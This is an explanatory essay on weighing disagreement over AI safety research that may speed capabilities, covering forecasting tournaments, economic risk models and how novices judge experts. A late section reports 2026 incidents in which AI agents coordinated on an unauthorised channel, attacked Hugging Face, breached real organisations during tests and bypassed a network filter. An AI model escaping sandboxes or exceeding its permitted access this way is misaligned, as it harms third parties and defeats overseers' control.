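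That would let Tom keep his opinion, but it is a little too convenient in a field that sorts people by their beliefs. Researchers who treat as peers only those who agree with them about neighbouring questions will hardly ever meet a disagreement that should change their minds. Christensen wants people to judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning under dispute. Tom could extend this to the whole cluster of questions and consider only things he and Maya both accept, such as which of them knows more about training models. If none of those things gives him reason to think the mistake is Maya's, he should move towards her view.

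Some evidence is also private. A company employee may have seen results from unreleased models that she can't describe to outsiders. Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking at a lawn. One sees the dean there, and the other sees nobody. Each has a private experience that supports their belief, but once they have talked, neither can assume that the other's eyes are at fault. If Maya says that confidential results support her, Tom should count this as some evidence that she is right, even though he can't inspect the results, but he should also allow for the chance that she has misread them.

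### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Even if Maya and Tom agree on every probability, they may make different choices because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that weighing mistakes is part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

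Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Maya and Tom could then agree on 55% without discussing their values.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas explained why this is difficult. Scientists make uncertain judgements long before they report a result. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms, but leaving them out will miss more real tumours. Measuring capability side effects involves similar choices, such as how much of the investment that followed ChatGPT to blame on RLHF.

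Christiano's A × B × C formula shows how weights alone can reverse a decision. Suppose Maya and Tom agree that A × B is 0.05, for example because safety researchers are 10% of the field and speed up capabilities half as much as they would if they were trying to. Maya sets C, the relative harm of a month of faster capabilities, at 10. The harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or half the benefit, so she concludes that the work is worth doing. Tom sets C at 30, above the break-even value of 20, so he puts the harm at 1.5 times the benefit and concludes that the work isn't worth doing.

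This doesn't by itself make both of them reasonable, because C is partly a factual estimate. If Tom thinks that 30 kinds of preparation for advanced AI matter as much as safety research and Maya thinks that only ten do, they disagree about the world, and one of them may have misread the evidence. But perhaps both estimate ten, and Tom triples that number because the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk. More forecasts or experiments won't settle that disagreement, and both choices could be defensible.

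One could object that "we should publish" is itself a claim, which Maya believes and Tom denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can restate disagreements about actions as disagreements about claims, although someone still has to choose what to do. Restated, Tom and Maya's disagreement becomes an ethical one about how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. If that question has a single right answer, one of them is mistaken, but they can still stop accusing each other of misunderstanding the technology.

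### How risk aversion can reverse the answer

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) analyses a much larger gamble, in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Whether he finds the gamble worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption makes a person better off by the same amount, without limit. If it is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become.

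In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, a number he says he made up. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, or $250,000 compared with $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they value staying alive more highly compared with further growth. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

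How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. Let c be consumption compared with today's level:

- With a coefficient of 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log(c) times consumption. This reaches 10 when c is about 55, after 40 years of growth, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%.
- With a coefficient of 2, it is worth 7c − 1 times consumption. This reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after only 4.5 years, and the total risk is about 4%.

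In an article by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Jones called the one-in-three gamble surprising. But in this model, risk aversion affects only how long people should use AI, not whether they should. Changing a factual assumption does reverse the answer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is already 12% at the start, and people should never use the AI, whichever of these risk-aversion coefficients they have.

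In Jones's second model, everyone instead faces the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, with and without medical progress that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
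| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Here a change in risk aversion alone can reverse the conclusion. If Maya and Tom both put the risk at 10%, but her coefficient of risk aversion is about 1 and his is 2, she should accept the gamble for faster growth and he should refuse it. If they learned that AI would also halve the death rate, both should accept. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, so medical progress matters much more to a cautious person than growth does.

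People can also criticise a coefficient for what it implies. With a coefficient of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that such a coefficient describes what people care about.

The model is only a rough guide to decisions about AI research. It leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, and the two sides argue mostly about these. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

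### Does a field gain when its members make different bets?

Feldman suggests that people may find the truth more easily if they argue for what seems right to them, even when the evidence doesn't justify believing it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher similarly argues that science can benefit when some people work on the less promising theory.

For example, ten researchers might choose between two approaches to alignment. If all ten work on the better one, it has a 65% chance of success. If only five do, it still has a 60% chance, because the last five add little. The worse approach has a 30% chance with five people. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, splitting the group gives a 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% chance that at least one works. So even if all ten agree about which approach is better, half of them should still work on the other.

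Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) provides a reason not to agree too quickly. In his simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. When everyone sees everyone else's results at once, a few unlucky early trials can make them all abandon the better method. Groups that share less information learn more slowly but make this mistake less often. Zollman compares this to the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea, later shown to be correct, that bacteria cause ulcers. The variety of views has to be temporary, though, because researchers who never change their minds won't benefit from the evidence.

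These arguments support having both theorists and people who experiment on current models. They also mean Maya can work on human feedback while believing it probably isn't the best approach.

These arguments are much less convincing for research that might bring dangerous AI closer. When an approach to ulcers fails, the researchers lose time and a funder loses money. If Maya's group publishes its method and Tom was right, the group can't take the method back, and the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

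Independent decisions make this worse. In the self-selection model, 31% of researchers wrongly think well of an area whose true value is −0.5. If ten groups have the same harmful method and each decides for itself whether to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69^10, or about 98%. The most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone, and it has probably overestimated the benefits. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

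Letting any one group veto publication is a poor rule too. If the method's true value is +0.5, each group has a 31% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten would block it. Blocking it would also hurt people who never took part, because they would lose a safeguard. If publication instead requires at least six of the ten groups to agree, they publish the harmful method only about 5% of the time, provided their errors are independent. The objection therefore gives Maya a strong reason not to decide alone, though it doesn't show that Tom is right about the method.

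### What makes a position unreasonable?

A position is unreasonable if it fails a simple check, not merely because it is wrong or outnumbered. In a variation on Christensen's restaurant example, the friend calculates that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. There is no need to move halfway toward her answer, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. If A is 10%, setting B at 10 fails a similar check, because research papers alone could hardly cause that much capabilities progress.

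A researcher is also being unreasonable if they apply a standard only where it helps their case. If Maya excuses her method's side effects by saying others would have found the method within a year, she can't take full credit for its safety benefits, since those would have arrived within a year too. Tom can't call Maya's estimate of B a guess while treating his own as established.

Confidence has to match the evidence. Nobody has measured B or C well, so being certain of either is unreasonable, even if the number turns out to be right. Soares's claim that parts of alignment research need decades of sequential work is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence doesn't justify being sure of it.

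People often mistake the disagreement itself for proof that the other side can't think straight. Tom may have good reasons to distrust Maya's judgement, such as a series of failed forecasts, but her support for publishing isn't one of them.

Values should affect the decision but not the probabilities. Tom can demand strong evidence before he agrees to publish, because he thinks a mistake would be terrible. But if his dread of publishing also makes him lower his estimate that other labs will find the method, he counts the same harm twice, once in the probability and again in C.

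Finally, someone can have reasonable beliefs and still make an indefensible choice. Maya would do this if she set C at 10 by counting only the harm a faster pace does to her own field and ignoring everyone else it affects. Tom might refuse on principle to take part in anything that speeds up AI, whatever the value of A × B × C. That can be a defensible moral rule, but it isn't evidence that the project does more harm than good.

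## What happens when the two sides argue it out?

If people disagree about AI because each side has missed something the other knows, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested this twice. In 2022 it had 169 people discuss threats to humanity for four months, and they hardly changed one another's minds. In 2023 it chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them argue for eight weeks, with much the same result.

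Both studies examined how dangerous AI is, not which research areas do more good than harm. The level of danger matters less to the dispute over mixed research than one might expect. If AI is a hundred times less dangerous than Christiano thinks, faster capabilities do about a hundredth of the harm and faster safety research about a hundredth of the good, so C in his formula stays roughly the same. The level of danger matters much more to someone weighing mixed research against AI's benefits, or against a career in something else.

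### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants had incentives to predict accurately and to share their most persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

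Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought participants spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. The institute designed its next study partly to address such complaints.

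### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran in April and May 2023.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for these participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept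 either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra work, including attending question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists and reading a series of essays on why this may be the most important century. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

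The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but little of that was due to the sceptics. Three said that, soon after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth now thought an AI takeover that fell short of a catastrophe was more likely, and the sixth gave no reason.

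To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic's odds would have to rise from about 1:830 to 1:4. That would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Over the two months, the median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2.

Ignorance of the other side's case probably doesn't explain the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and their lists for the other side mostly matched what that side had written. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make developers careless, so Field's suggestion that sceptics don't know the safety literature doesn't fit them well. Still, listing arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

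### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each. For each question, people estimated how likely an event was by 2030, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. In one example, a concerned participant starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to her starting point, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A yes would change her estimate by 18.8 points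 and a no by 4.7, so she should expect a change of 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare her with a sceptic, for whom a rise from 1% to 3% would be a large change. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit. At 25%, she has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the catastrophe, and after the answer she would have 0.77 on average. The question removes about 5% of her uncertainty, while an oracle who told her the outcome would remove all of it. For the sceptic in their second example, who starts at 1%, the reduction is about 9%. For at least half of each group, the best question was worth at least 5–10% as much as an oracle.

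The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. But the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

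Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people argue about constantly, were weak cruxes for both groups. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied the same measure to 75 questions about AI risk drawn from interviews with 24 experts and forecasters.

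Someone who expects their estimate to change little isn't necessarily closed-minded. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can consistently see at most a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%, because that chance alone contributes the full 0.1% (0.1 × 1% = 0.1%). If she thought the rise was more likely, her estimate should already be higher.

The wording of a question can also hide a disagreement. When both sides are asked what they would believe if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically counts as resistance.

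### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

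Part of that 405-year gap may come from ambiguity in the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count if people relied on AI advisers that really represented their interests.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median sceptic gave 30%. These outcomes included the loss of half the population and human wellbeing below 4 out of 10, so the similar totals don't mean the groups agreed about extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%, so the sceptics doubted more than AI's ability to kill the last survivors.

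The two sides based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. Sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

They also disagreed about who has to prove what. The sceptics pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100: developers would have to build a superintelligence, it would have to want to harm people, and every attempt to stop it would have to fail. A concerned participant replied that survival requires many things to go *right*. With five independent steps, these two ways of putting it can produce the groups' original medians:

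- If catastrophe requires all five steps to go wrong and each has a 25% chance of doing so, the risk is 0.25^5, or 0.1%.
- If safety requires all five steps to go right and each has a 94.4% chance of doing so, the risk is 1 − 0.944^5, or 25%.

The number of steps and the percentages are made up, but they show how much the estimate depends on whether the bad outcome or the good one requires every step to happen. The steps probably aren't independent either, since an AI capable of deceiving its developers may also be good at avoiding shutdown. That would raise the sceptics' 0.1% and lower the 25% in the second calculation, because if failures tend to happen together, the chance that none happens is higher.

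The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted real demonstrations. That rule is sensible for most forecasts, but it is harder to rely on when the demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. Some sceptics seemed to recognise this. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

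### Which side forecasts better?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

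| AI outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the combination would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how quickly AI improved at reading and reasoning, so they are closer to a single result, which favors the specialists by a factor of about 2.5.

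The specialists' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

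As a group, the more worried specialists made better predictions about AI. But when the institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may understand AI progress without knowing whether capable systems will be dangerous. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study expected very capable AI by 2100. Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts and forecasters "might both be wrong".

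Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought language models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then tested the models and found that they already did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its new panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A commenter's figures show that this was only five problems out of 15, but reaching the 2030 forecast so early still suggests that the forecast was too low.

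The superforecasters on the panel have since moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. The median expert and the median superforecaster now both give an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

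Nine months of news seem to have brought these groups closer together than months of argument brought the earlier groups, although these are different people answering a different question. A technology can have a huge impact without being dangerous, and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

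### Reasonable, stubborn or badly tested?

A charitable reading of the 2023 study is that both groups were reasonable. An argument should change people's minds only if it tells them something new, and the sceptics had already heard many of the arguments during the tournament. Several concerned participants did change their estimates when governments began to act. Even so, the medians ended up more than 160 times apart, so at least one group must be badly wrong about the danger, whether or not it reasoned well. The philosophers who tell equally reliable people to meet halfway would have wanted far more movement. (It isn't obvious where halfway is, though. Between 0.1% and 25% it is about 12.5% if one averages the percentages, and 1.8% if one takes the midpoint of the odds on a ratio scale.)

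Karger and colleagues favor a less flattering explanation for the tournament. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when an embarrassing score was further in the future. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who honestly expects dangerous AI in the 2040s will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because the organisers could check them.

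Sceptics may be stubborn too. Both groups in the 2023 study found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect loyalty, or a sensible guess that trusted peers would change their minds only if they had learned something important.

The method also had weaknesses. Most of the cruxes got only ten minutes' thought, and nobody estimated what they would believe if several surprising things happened together. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether better questions, more time or meetings in person would have helped. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also change minds only some of the time. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

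The largest problem may be who took part. The organisers chose the sceptics partly because they still put the risk below 1% after four months of discussion in 2022, and the concerned participants partly because they could present the worried side's case well. These were probably some of the hardest people to persuade. People with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have been open to either side, were largely left out. The groups were also tiny (the median of 11 people is one person's estimate), and neither was a random sample of forecasters, AI researchers or safety researchers. The study is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's case and still disagree enormously, but we can't learn much from it about how a typical machine learning researcher would respond to eight weeks of the same arguments.

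Stubbornness will be easier to detect in 2030, because the participants wrote down in advance how they would respond to particular events. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, it will be hard to defend sceptics who don't raise their estimates as they said they would. The same goes for concerned participants who stay just as worried if the abilities never appear.

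## How should a newcomer judge between experts who contradict each other?

One experienced researcher may tell a newcomer to AI safety that interpretability research (reading a model's internal workings) is dangerous, while another tells her that this worry is paralysing. Both know far more than she does, so she can't check which is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that someone in her position can sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

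### What the experts argue

A listener can learn something from a debate even if she can't follow the technical points. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. He trusts speed and polish less, which a skilled debater or a coached witness can show without knowing much.

In disputes about mixed research, the newcomer can often go further and judge the arguments themselves. Christiano's estimate, for example, is just the product of three numbers. Although she needs technical knowledge to tell whether a method makes training cheaper, she can notice without it that a conclusion holds if C is 10 but not if it is 100, or that an expert has moved from "this could speed up AI" to "this does more harm than good" without giving a number.

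### Who agrees with them, and who certified them

Suppose an expert judges research areas correctly 70% of the time, and a newcomer starts with no opinion, at 50%. If the expert calls an area harmful, the newcomer should raise her estimate that it is harmful to 70%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 84%. But colleagues who only repeat what the first expert says should not change her estimate, however many of them there are.

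Goldman shows that a second person's agreement with an expert counts as further evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when he is wrong. For example, a newcomer might be 70% confident that an expert is right before learning that a colleague agrees with him. If the colleague would agree 90% of the time when the expert is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong, the agreement multiplies the newcomer's odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises her confidence to 78%.

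In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that copied opinions aren't always worthless, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. His reply would fit cases where people choose carefully whom to follow, since a large following is then a sign of quality. A large following is weaker evidence in AI safety, where people may follow an expert because they already share that expert's fears or hopes.

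Agreement within a single research area is even weaker evidence, because people who think the area is harmful mostly don't join it. A newcomer learns more when people from rival areas agree.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can judge whether a method would make training cheaper, but no degree covers whether that saving is worth having a month less to prepare for advanced AI. A newcomer should therefore give credentials weight on the technical questions but not on trade-offs like this one.

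### Who gains from being believed

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies funding studies of their most promising drugs, but few readers would trust the two groups of studies equally.

Salaries and shares could bias the judgement of researchers at AI companies, but their critics have interests too. A nonprofit that warns of extinction could lose donors if the danger turned out to be small, and a writer who became known for opposing a research area would be embarrassed to endorse it. The financial stakes are usually larger at the companies, but reputation can matter as much to a person as money, so it is hard to tell whose judgement suffers more.

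Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders can't detect them by asking more members. For example, a field might exaggerate its results to attract funding. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommends that interpretability researchers achieve more "concrete wins" in improving models, partly so that they meet less scepticism and attract more colleagues. This is sensible advice for winning respect, but it also gives the field a reason to do research that makes models more capable as a side effect.

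Statements that go against a speaker's interests are useful to a newcomer. Potts calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, yet he writes that it has not come close to making AI safer. It would have been easier for him to claim the opposite, so his admission deserves more weight than the same remark from someone in a rival field.

### Track records and the incidents of 2026

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something about the subject.

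The central claims about mixed research never become this easy to check. Nobody will observe when AGI would have arrived without RLHF. Forecasting scores are a poor substitute, because people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about long-run risk. The remaining evidence comes from events such as those of summer 2026, which both sides can claim as support.

In July about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations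 (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

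Someone who thinks mixed research is reckless would say they expected this, because work that makes agents more reliable also encourages companies to give those agents more to do. Someone who thinks avoiding it is overcautious could also say they expected it, since they think dangerous behaviour will appear anyway and it is better to have people at the companies who can recognise it and stop.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the first expert would have given such a year an 80% chance and the second 60%. A newcomer who began undecided should move from 50% to only 57% in favour of the first, because the odds rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.6. To learn more from the next incident, she could ask both experts for their real forecasts now.

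The incidents are much better evidence about how companies work than about the research itself, because OpenAI or Anthropic could have done the same RLHF and interpretability research with properly isolated tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, which should concern anyone thinking of relying on OpenAI's monitoring. The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents companies from stopping, although a company that can stop for a few weeks may not be able to stop for a year.

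An incident counts for or against a research area only if the two are connected. The breaches and pauses alone don't establish a connection. Investigators might find one, for example if the agents could coordinate only because of a technique from safety research, or if an interpretability tool had given a warning before the attack.

### Why "both have a point" isn't neutral

A newcomer who assumes that the truth is probably midway between two confident experts can get different answers depending on how she writes their estimates down. Suppose one says that a project does 0.01 units of harm for each unit of good, and the other says 10. The midpoint is about 5 units of harm for each unit of good. If she instead writes the same estimates as units of good for each unit of harm, they become 100 and 0.1, and the midpoint is about 50, which is only 0.02 units of harm for each unit of good.

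| What she averages | Harm per unit of good | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm divided by good (0.01 and 10) | 5 | Drop the project |
| The same figures on a ratio scale | 0.32 | Go ahead |
| Good divided by harm (100 and 0.1) | 0.02 | Go ahead |

To choose between these answers, she has to find out what the experts disagree about. They might agree that the project does one unit of good, while one expects 0.01 units of harm and the other expects 10. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, she should expect about 5 units of harm and drop the project. She should drop it even if she gives the worried expert only an 11% chance of being right. They might instead agree that the project does one unit of harm, while one expects 100 units of good and the other expects 0.1. If she again thinks each is equally likely to be right, she should expect about 50 units of good. She should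 go ahead unless she is more than 99% sure that the worried expert is right.

She should also check each figure before giving it half the weight. With A at 10% and C at 10, a harm ratio of 10 implies a B of 10, which is far too high to be plausible for research papers alone. Averaging also gives exaggerated figures more influence. If the worried expert had said 100 instead of 10, the simple average would have risen from 5 to 50 without any new evidence.

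Giving both sides equal time causes a similar problem, because a debate with one speaker on each side looks the same whether the evidence is evenly divided or nearly all on one side. Counting the experts on each side wouldn't fix this either. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice wouldn't have good reason to trust the creationists more, because creationists depend more on a few opinion leaders.

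### Three questions to ask about a claim

A newcomer can ask whether a claim gives a mechanism and the size of the effect, rather than look for a midpoint between the experts. "RLHF is reckless" gives neither. The critic who argued with Christiano gave both, by estimating how many weeks closer RLHF had brought AGI through ChatGPT and the investment it attracted. This allowed people to dispute each step of the argument, which they did.

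A newcomer can also check whether an expert's argument would apply equally to every project. "Any progress brings AGI closer" is an objection to all useful AI research, and "someone else would have done it" is a defense of all of it. Both may be true of a particular project, but they help her choose between two projects only if the expert explains why they apply more to one than the other.

Finally, she can ask what result would change the expert's mind, and then check for that result. An expert who can't name one may still be right, but the newcomer can't find out by waiting for evidence.

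### Is interpretability research dangerous?

The warning the newcomer heard probably comes from Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He expects that if researchers understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will come across serious capability improvements first. He wants them to stop publishing before that happens, and to share results only with people who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. But he supports the field. He thought it was not yet close to such discoveries and that secrecy would slow its growth. He was much more worried about open capabilities research.

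The word "paralysing" comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Hobbhahn and Chan asked him and several others for their views in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Nanda thinks researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. He objects to worrying about indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or making a basic discovery that others later build on, because he thinks they are too hard to predict. He tells beginners to "chill out", since an unsupervised first project probably won't produce good research, let alone a capabilities advance.

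So the two experts disagree less than "dangerous" and "paralysing" suggest. Both want the field to grow. Soares is warning about a later stage of the research, while Nanda is complaining about how people behave now. They still disagree about secrecy. Soares would like a research community that shares its results only internally, and Nanda wants to publish and bring in academics, including some who are excited about capabilities.

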